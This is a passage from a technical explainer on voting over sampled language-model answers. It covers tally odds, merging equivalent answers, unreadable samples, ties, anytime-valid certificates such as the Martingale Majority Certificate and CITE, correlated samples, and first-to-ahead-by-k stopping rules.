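| 16–13–4–4–3 | 40% | 3 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 21–19–0–0–0 | 52.5% | 2 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 16–9–8–7–0 | 40% | 7 | 959 to 1 | 99.8% |

The leaders in the 5–2–1–1–1 and 16–13–4–4–3 tallies have different shares but the same margin, so they have the same odds, about 19 to 1. The last column accounts for all five options. In the 5–2–1–1–1 tally, the three answers with one vote each are only four votes behind the leader, and together they are slightly more likely to be correct than the runner-up. In the 16–13–4–4–3 tally, the minor answers are too far behind to matter, so its leader is more likely to be correct despite having a smaller share. A majority rule would accept only the 21–19 tally, whose leader is the least likely of the four to be correct.

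Giving every sample one vote is also appropriate under these assumptions. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, recall that when independent voters have different, known accuracies, the best rule for two options weights each vote by $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the voter's accuracy. Samples of one model's answer to one question all have the same accuracy, so their votes should have equal weight.

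### Where the formula breaks down

The formula needs a value of $p$, which is usually unknown and varies by question. The leading answer's share of the votes is then informative again, because it helps show how easy the question is. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 60% on the other half, and the user cannot tell the two halves apart. A 3–0 tally has probability $0.5(0.9^3+0.6^3)$ if the leader is correct and $0.5(0.1^3+0.4^3)$ if it is wrong, so the odds that the leader is correct are about 14.5 to 1. A 21–18 tally has the same three-vote margin, but it almost certainly comes from a harder question, so the odds are only $(0.6/0.4)^3$, or about 3.4 to 1.

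Even a precise vote share cannot show on its own whether the most frequent answer is right. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities*, observed that if 60% of voters support one of two propositions, their average accuracy must be either 0.60 or 0.40. If a model is equally likely to have either accuracy, the tally cannot distinguish the two cases, and a larger sample only measures the split more exactly. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as the model's record on similar questions with known answers.

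Many questions also have no obvious value of $k$. The answer to the bicycle question could be any whole number from 0 to 60, and an open-ended calculation could have thousands of possible answers. With $p = 0.4$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the formula would give odds of 666 to 1 for a one-vote lead. Those odds would be justified only if all 999 wrong answers were equally likely, but some mistakes are much more likely than others, such as forgetting to subtract the distance after the second stop.

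A lead can be much weaker evidence when some wrong answers are more likely than others. Suppose that a model easily confuses two answers and gives the correct one with probability 0.40 and the other with probability 0.35, whichever of them is correct, while the remaining answers have the same probabilities in both cases. Each vote of the lead multiplies the odds by $0.40/0.35$, or 1.14, so a three-vote lead favors the leading answer by about 1.5 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. The 16–13–4–4–3 tally looks like such a case. If four wrong answers each had a probability of 0.15, at least one of them would reach 13 votes in fewer than 2% of tallies, so the runner-up's 13 votes are evidence against the assumption of equally likely wrong answers that gave 19 to 1.

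The leader can even be the less likely answer. List and Goodin infer from their theorem, by Bayesian reasoning, that the plurality winner is more likely to be correct than any other option. That inference needs some symmetry between the options, which the theorem does not require. Suppose that a model checks programs for a certain bug, and that half the programs have it. When the bug is absent, the model says so in 95% of samples, but when it is present, the model reports it in only 55%. The correct answer is the more probable one in both cases, so the vote would be right with enough samples. Now suppose that six of ten samples report no bug and four report one. Four false alarms are very unlikely from a model that raises them 5% of the time:

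$$\frac{P(\text{tally}\mid\text{bug})}{P(\text{tally}\mid\text{no bug})} = \frac{0.55^4 \times 0.45^6}{0.05^4 \times 0.95^6} \approx 165.$$

The odds are about 165 to 1 that the program has the bug, although "no bug" is the answer in 60% of the samples. A user who knew the model's two error rates should choose the minority answer.

### What a probability above one half adds

An answer whose true probability is above one half must be the model's mode, because all the other answers together have less than half. If the correct answer's probability is above one half, a large enough vote will select it, and this requires no assumptions about the errors.

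The correct answer needs a probability above one half to be the likely winner only in the worst case, when every error falls on the same wrong answer. If the errors are divided among several wrong answers, the same probability makes the correct answer much more likely to win. In List and Goodin's calculations with 51 voters, a correct option with a probability of 0.51 wins 55.7% of the time against one rival with 0.49, but 97.2% of the time against two rivals with 0.25 and 0.24. In Bay and Yearick's data, most of the correct answers chosen by the vote had a probability of one half or less.

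The guarantee applies to the model's probability of giving an answer, which can differ from that answer's share of the answers in one sample. In the 40-sample example, the correct answer gets a majority 7.4% of the time, although its probability is only 0.40. The guarantee also does not ensure that the answer is correct, since a wrong answer with a probability above one half is also the mode.

The guarantee for a probability above one half applies to a single answer, not to a group of correct ones. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) considers questions with several valid answers that share a total probability $\rho$ equally and one invalid answer with probability $1-\rho$. If there are more than $\rho/(1-\rho)$ valid answers, the invalid answer is the mode even when $\rho$ is above one half. Suppose someone asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, and the model answers 23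 with probability 0.3, 29 with probability 0.3 and 27, which is not prime, with probability 0.4. Sixty percent of its answers are correct, but a large vote will almost always return 27. A program that tested each answer for primality would find a correct one among five samples 99% of the time.

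## Which answers count as the same, and what the share is a share of

The same answer can take several forms, and a program that compares text will count them as different answers. The tallies so far have not accounted for this. Whoever runs the count must decide which forms to merge and which samples to leave out, and either decision can create or destroy a majority before any voting rule applies.

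### One answer written three ways

Suppose someone samples 40 answers from a language model when asking for the probability that two tosses of a fair coin give exactly one head. The correct answer is one half. A common mistake is to treat no heads, one head and two heads as equally likely, which gives 1/3. The votes below are invented.

| Answer as written | Votes | Vote share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1/3 | 14 | 35% |
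| 1/2 | 10 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 17.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 1/4 | 4 | 10% |

If the program counts answers as written, the wrong answer 1/3 wins with 14 of the 40 votes, and no answer has a majority. Once the program merges 1/2, 0.5 and 50%, the correct answer has 22 votes, or 55%, and leads by eight. Counting the three forms separately splits the vote, as similar candidates can in an election, except that here the candidates are the same answer written in three ways.

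In stored answers to one MATH question, Gui and colleagues found four correct outputs that gave 11/2 and nine that gave 5.5, which their program counted separately. With the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, correct outputs fell into more than one group on 123 of 500 questions. When the researchers used the answer key to merge all the correct forms, the accuracy of a nine-sample vote rose only from 54.92% to 55.76%, so splitting seldom changed the winner. It affects a majority rule more, because it lowers the leader's share even when the leader still has the most votes.

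### Rules for merging

Exact match counts two answers as the same only if their text is identical. It suits option letters, and most programs tidy the text before comparing it. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) gives a separate rule for each type of answer. For short text, the program ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles. For numbers, it strips units and thousands separators and allows a difference of about one part in a million. Such rules need care with the coin question, because a program that only deletes the percent sign turns 50% into 50 and counts it as different from 0.5.

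Mathematical normalisation goes further by parsing an answer as an expression. Gui and colleagues compared a parser called Math-Verify with a simpler rule that copies the contents of the model's last answer box. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's outputs, the vote scored 54.92% with the parser and 37.36% with the box rule. Much of that gap arose because 36.5% of the outputs had no usable box. For a further-trained version of the model, which nearly always filled in the box, the two scores differed by only 0.12 points. The benefit of a better parser therefore depends on how consistently the model formats its answers.

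Looser rules can make the result depend on the order of counting. In Chejarla's rule for dates, a missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. Suppose two samples give the January date, two give the February date and one gives only the year. If a program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group, all five samples join one group when "2000" comes first, but they split 3–2 when it comes last. Chejarla's own decision procedure avoids the problem by comparing every other answer with one fixed reference answer.

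Answers written as sentences need to be clustered by meaning. A common method uses a language-inference model to test whether each of two answers implies the other, and merges them if both tests succeed. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes how this method failed on a question about the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details. The short answer, which named only Canberra, did not imply those details, so the program treated nearly unanimous samples as almost complete disagreement. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample and cluster the short answers.

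*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that clustering errors can make agreement look too low by splitting equivalent answers, or too high by merging different ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) audited the clustering of ten responses to each of 100 questions and found 94% of it correct. Most of the errors were splits, typically between different wordings of "I am not sure". Wrong merges also occur. Chejarla notes that the date rule treats "2000" and 1 January 2000 as agreeing even if only one of them matches the source document.

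For anyone relying on a majority, wrongly merging two answers is more dangerous than wrongly splitting one. Suppose a model is asked 40 times whether a patient can take a certain medicine, and it answers "yes" 18 times, "no" 12 times and "not on an empty stomach" 10 times. A program that merges the last two answers reports a 55% majority for "no", which only 30% of the samples gave. A wrong split can also change the winner, but it cannot produce a false majority, because no group gains votes.

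### Letting a model find the consensus

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the sampled responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. This method needs no program to extract and compare answers, and it works even when no two responses match. In one example the answers were lists, and the model chose the list whose entries appeared most often in the others.

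With eight samples, the method nearly matched an ordinary vote on maths. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for the vote, and 37.4% on MATH, against 37.9%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the method raised the share of free-form answers rated truthful from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%. But accuracy on GSM8K fell when the researchers used 16 samples instead of 8, which they suggest may reflect the model's difficulty with long prompts and its imperfect counting. The method also returns a response without a tally, so nobody can check whether that response had a majority.

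Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compare responses numerically instead. Their method adds six trained "summary tokens" to the end of each response and averages the model's internal representations of them, which gives one vector per response. Training moves the vectors of responses with the same answer closer together and pushes the others apart. It changes only the six tokens' embeddings, the numbers that represent them inside the model, and leaves the rest of the model alone. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of responses $i$ and $j$, each of the $N$ responses receives the score

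$$w_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}e^{S_{ij}/0.5}.$$

The response with the highest score wins. The exponential gives close neighbors more weight, so a response in a large, tight group scores well even with some distant outliers. An optional step called Dynamic Top-K estimates the size of the leading group from the point where similarity drops most sharply, and excludes responses beyond that point.

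Oh and Lee tested three models with ten samples per question. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six short-answer tests and a set of long-answer tests, without the optional step.

| Model | Exact-match vote, short | Universal, short | Latent, short | Universal, long | Latent, long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
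| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

The latent method performs the same as exact matching on short answers, so its advantage is that it also handles long ones. It added at most 0.9% to running time, compared with 7% to 18% for Universal Self-Consistency. It also chose a response from the plurality, the largest group, more often: 97.8% of the time on short answers and 92.4% on long ones, compared with 88.2% and 79.6% for Universal Self-Consistency. The long-answer figures depend on another model, GPT-4.1, whose clustering determined which group was largest.

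Finding the plurality more reliably did not always produce better answers. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, the latent method picked from the largest group more often than the universal method (94.1% against 86.5%), but its answers were truthful less often (48.8% against 50.6%). Oh and Lee suggest that the universal method sometimes arrives, through reasoning, at a better answer than the most common one.

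Its scores are not vote shares either, so a cut-off of one half has no special meaning for them. More samples can also make the groups less distinct. In the extended 2025 version of the paper, Dynamic Top-K chose from the largest group on 93.6% of TruthfulQA questions with five samples but on 87.6% with 20.

### Samples without a usable answer

Some samples never produce an answer to merge, because the model reaches its length limit before answering, refuses, or finishes in a form that the parser cannot read. If, for example, the leading answer has 19 of 40 samples, other answers have 15 and six are unreadable, the leader's share depends on how the program treats those six. Dropping them gives the leader 19 of 34 votes, or 55.9%, while keeping them in the total gives it 19 of 40, or 47.5%. A majority rule therefore accepts the answer only if the program drops the unreadable samples. Argentina's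 treatment of blank ballots can similarly decide whether a candidate passes 45%.

If all six samples had been readable, the leader's share could have been anywhere from 47.5% to 62.5%. Keeping them in the total gives the lowest possible share, so an answer that passes 50% this way would have a majority however the missing samples had turned out. Dropping them gives the right share only if they would have split like the others. That is doubtful for outputs cut off at a length limit, since long reasoning may be a sign that the model was having difficulty. If 34 of 40 samples are refusals and four of the other six agree, dropping the refusals gives the leader a 67% share, even though only 10% of the samples gave that answer.

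Researchers handle unreadable answers differently. Scorio, an open-source library for voting over sampled answers, ignores them. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, also drops them, which has little effect there because the parser could read 99.5% of one model's samples and 98.6% of the other's. Under another convention, all unreadable outputs count as one shared wrong answer, which can then win the vote.

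When many outputs are unreadable, the choice of whether to count them can affect the result more than anything else. Gui and colleagues analyzed answers from Vicuna-13B, an early open model, to Snarks, a test that asks which of two sentences is sarcastic. With nine samples per question, the vote was right 68.3% of the time when they dropped unreadable outputs and 19.2% when they counted them all as the same wrong answer. The correct answer had more than half of all nine samples only 15.5% of the time. With two options, plurality and majority differ only through ties and missing votes, so nearly all of the gap between 68.3% and 15.5% comes from whether the total includes unreadable outputs.

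### Two options, four options or no list

An answer with 60% of the votes can lead the runner-up by different margins, depending on how many answers are possible. With two options, the runner-up has the other 40%. With four, the runner-up may have as little as 13.3%, if the other three options split the remainder equally. On an open-ended question, the remaining votes may all be for different answers.

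The number of options also affects how easily an answer reaches a majority by chance. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options, the probability that some option gets at least five of nine votes is

$$k\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^j\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{9-j}.$$

| Options | Chance that pure guessing produces a majority |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 19.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
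| 1,000 | effectively 0 |

With two options and no missing votes, a 50% rule filters out nothing, even if the model answers at random. With ten options, a majority is strong evidence that the model favors that answer, but not that the answer is correct. The rule also rejects more correct winners when the vote can split among more answers. Gui and colleagues compared how often the correct answer won a plurality with how often it won a majority of all nine samples from code-davinci-002, an old OpenAI model. The gap was 0.5 percentage points on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and 5.5 points on a date test with no fixed options, though missing answers contributed to both gaps.

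The number of printed options can still be a poor guide to how widely votes spread. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match, using two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off. If errors were spread evenly, they would match 33% of the time with four options and 11% with ten. The measured rate was 61–77% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options, and 59–77% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Most of the extra options attracted few votes. The rate was lower on open-ended maths, at 30–51% on MATH-500 and 10–26% on problems from AIME, a harder competition. Wrong votes can therefore be about as concentrated on a ten-option test as on a four-option one, and a 50% rule is likely to reject fewer winners on either than on AIME.

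The count of options is also wrong if the parser accepts answers that aren't among the question's choices. Before Althoubi removed such outputs, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on the four-option test.

### How often the vote ties

A plurality rule sometimes has to break a tie for first place, but a majority rule never does, because two answers cannot both have more than half the votes. In Zhang, Tang and colleagues' *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), the vote tied in 7.5% of runs on AIME and 0.8% on GPQA-Diamond, with 50 samples per run. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports 49 ties in 1,837 votes, or 2.7%, on a multiple-choice video test with 16 samples.

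Many programs break a tie by choosing the answer that appeared first. This is fair if the samples are independent, because answers with equal counts are then equally likely to come first. An alphabetical rule favors option A over option D every time the two tie, and would have changed 26 of the 49 tied results in the video test. Bahuguna stated in the first two versions of the paper that ties were broken at random, but the code broke them alphabetically. The difference affected only the third decimal place and changed none of the paper's conclusions.

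*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) lists two alternatives to picking a tied answer at random: report that there is no consensus, or draw more samples until one answer leads. More samples will not help if the tied answers are 11/2 and 5.5, because these are the same answer and the program should have merged them before counting.

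## How many samples establish the model's most likely answer

Even when a program has merged and counted the answers correctly, the leading answer may be ahead by luck, as 25 may be in the bicycle tally. Statistical methods can certify that an answer is the model's mode while limiting the probability of error. Such a certificate is not evidence that the answer is true, because the mode may be wrong.

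### A bound for a fixed number of samples

Suppose that a model chooses among $k$ possible answers, and let $d$ be the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, prove that the mode fails to win a vote over $n$ independent samples with probability at most

$$(k-1)\,e^{-nd^2/2}.$$

The proof compares the mode with one rival at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score per sample is the difference between the two probabilities, which is at least $d$. The rival ties or beats the mode only if the total score is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, gives this a probability of at most $e^{-nd^2/2}$. Multiplying by $k-1$ bounds the probability that any rival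 ties or beats the mode.

To keep the error below 5%, solve for $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{2}{d^2}\ln\frac{k-1}{0.05}.$$

With four options, the logarithm is $\ln 60$, or about 4.09.

| Gap between the two likeliest answers | Samples sufficient for 5% error |
|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | 91 |
| 0.20 | 205 |
| 0.10 | 819 |
| 0.05 | 3,276 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed. A better proof could not remove this relationship. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that with $1/d^2$ samples or fewer, the vote in some cases misses the mode with a probability that does not shrink as the gap narrows. The number of options matters much less, because it appears only inside the logarithm. For a gap of 0.1, going from four options to 1,000 raises the requirement from 819 samples to 1,981.

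Hoeffding's bound is often far too cautious. In the earlier example, where the correct answer had a probability of 0.40 and four wrong answers had 0.15 each, the correct answer failed to win outright in 5.1% of 40-sample tallies. Hoeffding's bound on that failure rate is 115%, which guarantees nothing. The Chernoff–Markov bound, also in Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's paper, gives 34%.

Hoeffding's bound is loose partly because it depends only on the gap between the two probabilities, not on their size. A gap of 0.1 is easier to detect between 0.15 and 0.05 than between 0.50 and 0.40, because fewer samples go to the two answers and the difference between their counts fluctuates less. By the Chernoff–Markov bound, 111 samples are enough to put the mode ahead of that one rival with 95% probability in the easier case, and 537 in the harder one.

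A user cannot apply either bound directly, because the model's probabilities are unknown before sampling. The gap seen in the tally is not a safe substitute, since it varies by chance. Sampling until the leader looks safely ahead creates a new problem.

### Checking a running tally

Suppose that a model gives answers A and B with equal probability, so it has no single most likely answer. In an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, applied once after 20 samples, a split of 15–5 or wider is significant, and this happens by chance 4.1% of the time. If someone instead applies the same test after every sample and stops at the first significant result, they can stop at 6–0 or 8–1. The probability of declaring a false winner then rises to 10.7% within 20 samples, and to 100% if sampling can continue forever.

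The ordinary test limits the error at one sample size chosen in advance. If the user keeps checking and stops only when the lead is significant, each extra check makes it more likely that they will stop on a lead produced by chance. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever declaring a false winner, no matter how often the user checks or why they stop.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money. Before each sample, the bettor stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current wealth on answer A against answer B. A vote for A multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$, a vote for B multiplies it by $1-\lambda$, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. After $N_A$ votes for A and $N_B$ for B, the wealth is

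$$(1+\lambda)^{N_A}(1-\lambda)^{N_B}.$$

If A is no more likely than B, the bet is at best fair, so the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds one unit. The wealth therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, because otherwise the bettor could plan to stop at 20 and expect to finish with more than one. This is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) explains how it makes a test valid at any stopping time. A user who waits for a wealth of 20 before declaring A more likely than B has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so falsely.

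The bicycle tally falls well short of this standard. With 16 votes against 9, even a bettor who knew the most profitable fixed stake in advance, 0.28, would have finished with only 2.7 units. If the votes kept the same proportions, that bettor's wealth would reach 20 units after about 120 samples. The betting test needs more votes because it doesn't use the assumed probabilities behind the earlier odds of 959 to 1 in favor of 25.

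### The Martingale Majority Certificate

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan use this kind of test to decide when to stop sampling. Their Martingale Majority Certificate takes its name from the mathematical term for a fair game. It keeps two betting accounts, each starting with one unit, and works as follows:

1. Before each draw, note the current leader and runner-up.
2. Draw a sample. In one account, bet on the leader against the runner-up. In the other, bet on the leader against all the remaining answers combined, leaving out the runner-up.
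3. Stop and certify the leader when both accounts have reached $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For 5%, this is 20.
4. If the samples run out first, return the leader without a certificate.

The second comparison spares the program from testing the leader against every possible answer. If the leader is more likely than all the remaining answers combined, it is more likely than any one of them. But this is a stronger condition than being the mode. Let $p_A$ be the leader's probability and $p_B$ the runner-up's. The certificate requires

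$$p_A > p_B \quad\text{and}\quad p_A > 1-p_A-p_B.$$

Any answer with a probability above one half meets both conditions. An answer can also meet them without a majority, but its probability must be above one third. This is because the second condition requires $2p_A+p_B$ to exceed 1, and since $p_B$ is smaller than $p_A$, $3p_A$ must exceed 1 too. Together, the conditions are therefore stricter than a plurality and weaker than a majority. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan considered including the runner-up among the remaining answers, but this would have required an absolute majority, which they call "unnecessarily strong".

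| Model's probabilities | Leader is the mode | Leader exceeds the rest without the runner-up | Leader has a majority |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | Yes | Yes, 0.55 to 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Yes | Yes, 0.40 to 0.25 | No |
| 0.40 and four answers at 0.15 | Yes | No, 0.40 to 0.45 | No |
| 0.30, 0.10 and sixty answers at 0.01 | Yes | No, 0.30 to 0.60 | No |

The certificate can therefore accept a leader that is five percentage points ahead but not one that is 25 points ahead. For the last two rows, more sampling does not help, and the rule would certify the leader only by chance, with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The fourth leader is three times as likely as its nearest rival, but the sixty rare answers together are more likely than the leader.

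A more general version compares the leader separately with several runners-up before combining the rest. Two comparisons would be enough for the third row. The fourth row would require 32, covering the runner-up and 31 of the rare answers, to bring the remainder below 0.30.

Being able to certify an answer does not make it cheap. By Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's approximation, a certificate at 5% error takes about

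$$\frac{2(p_A+p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

samples when the comparison with the runner-up is the harder of the two. For probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, this comes to about 1,800.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the rule on MATH-500 with a limit of 100 samples per problem and a permitted error of 10%. It used an average of 74.9 samples with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86.5 with the smaller 1.5B version, and the accuracy of the vote hardly changed. According to the formula, raising the permitted error to 40% should have reduced the samples needed for each certificate by about 60%, but the averages fell only to 73.1 and 81.8. Many problems probably reached the 100-sample limit without a certificate. At the 10% setting, the 1.5B model's vote was right on only 36.8% of the problems, because the permitted error covers only mistakes in identifying the model's most likely answer,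 and that answer can itself be wrong.

The proof also has a gap, found by Ota and colleagues. The accounts keep their money when the leader changes. If 25 leads for the first 30 draws and 40 then overtakes it, the bets on 40 continue with money won by betting on 25. The published theorem covers cases where the same comparison is unfavorable to the current leader at every draw. But a wrong leader when sampling stops means only that some comparison is unfavorable at that draw. Their repair opens separate accounts for each combination of leader and runners-up. The combinations share the permitted error, so each account has to reach a higher level. Despite the gap, the original rule issued false certificates at most 1.4% of the time in their simulations, within the 5% limit.

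### Certifying an answer chosen in advance

Ota and colleagues' own method, CITE, requires only that the answer be more likely than each rival individually. The user must specify the answer before drawing the samples that test it. Testing the leader of a tally on that same tally would break the guarantee, but the user can pick the answer from an earlier batch and leave that batch out of the test. Because the target never changes, no account includes winnings from a different answer.

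CITE divides the permitted error equally among three components:

- **A bet against the runner-up.** The wealth formula is the same as before, averaged over several stakes because nobody knows the best one. The wealth must reach $3/\varepsilon$, or 60 for a 5% error. Checking the runner-up is enough, since the wealth from betting against any answer with fewer votes would be at least as large.
- **A lower bound on the target's probability.** A second set of bets rules out values that are too low to explain how often the target has appeared. The resulting bound, $L_t$, changes with the number of samples $t$.
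- **An upper bound on unseen answers.** An answer with probability $u$ is still missing after $t$ draws with probability $(1-u)^t$, so a likely answer cannot stay hidden for long. The bound $U_t$ is the smallest $u$ for which $(1-u)^t/u \le \varepsilon/3$.

The rule stops and certifies the target once the wealth has reached $3/\varepsilon$ and $L_t$ is greater than $U_t$. The second condition guards against a rival that is more likely than the target but has not yet appeared. At 5% error, $U_t$ is about 14% after 40 samples and 6.6% after 100. The rule suits open-ended questions because the user does not need a list of possible answers.

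CITE can certify the leading answer when it has a probability of 0.30, the runner-up has 0.10, and sixty other answers have 0.01 each. The best stake against the runner-up is 0.5, which makes the logarithm of the wealth grow by an average of $0.30\ln 1.5 + 0.10\ln 0.5$, or 0.052, per sample. At this rate the wealth reaches 60 after about 78 samples. The actual rule needs somewhat more samples because it divides the wealth among several stakes.

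If $p_r$ is the target's probability and $\delta$ its lead over the likeliest rival, the expected number of samples grows no faster than

$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\delta^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/p_r)}{p_r},$$

apart from a constant factor. The first term is the cost of separating the target from its nearest rival, and the second is mainly the cost of ruling out unseen rivals. The total number of possible answers does not appear.

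Any method needs many samples when the two most likely answers have similar probabilities. Ota and colleagues prove a minimum average number of samples for any rule that certifies a prespecified answer with the same error guarantee. At 5% error, their formula gives at least 57 samples when the top two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, and about 1,800 when they are 0.40 and 0.35. A user who stops at 40 samples therefore cannot expect to certify a leader that is five percentage points ahead with any test.

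Ota and colleagues compared the methods on simulated answers and on two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the mode in 93.2% of runs with a limit of 512 samples, stopping after 234 on average. The Martingale Majority Certificate certified it in at most 0.2% of runs, even with a limit of 2,048. In two harder simulations, one with a near tie and one with very scattered answers, all the methods rarely certified an answer.

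The results with real models depended on how much the answers varied. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, and CITE issued about twice as many certificates as the Martingale Majority Certificate with a limit of 1,024 samples. On ER-REASON, the emergency-department test, the two methods' certification rates never differed by more than 5.4 percentage points. With Qwen3-30B there, CITE certified the mode at least 98% of the time after an average of about 12 samples. A conventional fixed-sample statistical test certified it 11.1% of the time, even with 256 or more samples.

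To look for false certificates, the researchers used each method to try to certify the runner-up instead. The highest false-certification rate for any method, problem and sample limit was 5.2%, for gpt-oss-20b on ER-REASON. No rate exceeded 1.2% for any other pair of model and test. Ota and colleagues attribute the excess over 5% to chance, given the number of comparisons.

### When samples are not independent

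All these guarantees assume independent samples. Separate responses to one prompt are independent, but some systems save computation by generating the start of a chain of reasoning once and sampling many continuations from it. Those continuations are not independent, because they all share the same opening steps, whether right or wrong.

Suppose a model begins the bicycle question with one of two plans. It draws the first plan 40% of the time, and 90% of the continuations from that plan answer 25 while 10% answer 40. It draws the second plan 60% of the time, and 10% of those continuations answer 25 while 90% answer 40. The model therefore answers 25 with probability 0.42 and 40 with probability 0.58, so 40 is the mode. But if a system draws one plan and samples only from it, it will draw the first plan 40% of the time, and with enough samples the test will then certify 25 as the mode. The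 test certifies the wrong answer about 40% of the time, although its nominal error rate is 5%.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe prove that the betting test is still valid in this situation, but for a narrower claim. It limits false statements about the answers that follow from the start actually drawn, not about the model's answers to the prompt in general. Additional continuations cannot close the difference. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two samples that share a start, the average of $n$ such samples is as precise an estimate of the overall probability as

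$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number never exceeds $1/\rho$. In the two-plan example $\rho$ is 0.63, so even a million continuations of one plan are worth only about 1.6 independent samples.

The same problem arises when someone pools samples from many questions to make a claim about a model's general consistency. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured this with Claude Haiku 4.5, using 300 questions from GSM8K and 150 from AIME. They drew 30 samples per question, used ten to choose an answer, and used the other 20 to test whether that answer's probability was above one half. This is a majority test because it compares the chosen answer with all the others combined.

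The correlation between samples from the same question was 0.435 on GSM8K and 0.480 on AIME, so extra samples from one question added little information about the whole set. This correlation made no practical difference on GSM8K, because the chosen answer received about 98% of the test samples on average. On AIME the chosen answer received only about 42.5% on average, but the test still certified a majority on 24% of the questions. In nearly all of these, the first ten samples had mostly agreed. The test certified a majority on all 26 questions with more than 90% agreement and on none of the 60 with 30% or less.

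Each certificate on AIME concerned one question and may be correct, but it would be a mistake to cite the certificates as evidence that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe also ran a test that treats each question's average as a single observation, and it did not certify that broader claim. For a fixed total number of samples, they show that this kind of test is most precise with one sample from each of as many questions as possible. More samples per question are worthwhile only if starting a new question uses extra resources. If it uses as much as four samples do, the best number at AIME's correlation is two per question.

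For a claim about one question, generating a fresh start for every sample removes the correlation that shared starts cause, but it gives up the saving in computation. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe did not measure this correlation, so it is unclear how much error it adds to certificates in practice.

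## Stopping when one answer leads by a fixed number of votes

Betting tests need many samples partly because they assume nothing about the model's accuracy. Someone who has already measured that accuracy on similar questions can use a simpler rule, which is to sample until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other and then return it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) call this first-to-ahead-by-$k$ voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, splits a long task into tiny steps and uses this rule to vote on each one separately.

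The rule requires a lead of $k$ votes, whatever the leader's share. With $k=3$ it accepts 3–0, 10–7 and 8–5–5, although the leader in the 8–5–5 tally has only 44% of the votes. The bicycle tally of 16–9–8–7 has no majority but would pass with $k=7$.

### The odds behind a fixed lead

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each sample is correct with probability $p$. As explained earlier, the odds that the leader is correct then depend only on its margin, and for a lead of $k$ votes they are $(p/(1-p))^k$. The rule always stops at a lead of exactly $k$, so the correct answer wins with probability

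$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 3, the fraction in brackets is 1/9, its cube is 1/729, and the vote is right 99.86% of the time. If $p$ is 0.6, even $k=10$ gives only 98.3%, and the vote takes about 48 samples on average, compared with 3.7 in the first case. This is still better than a fixed vote of 51 samples, which is right only 92.6% of the time when $p$ is 0.6. The lead rule stops early when one answer is clearly ahead and takes more samples when the tally is close.

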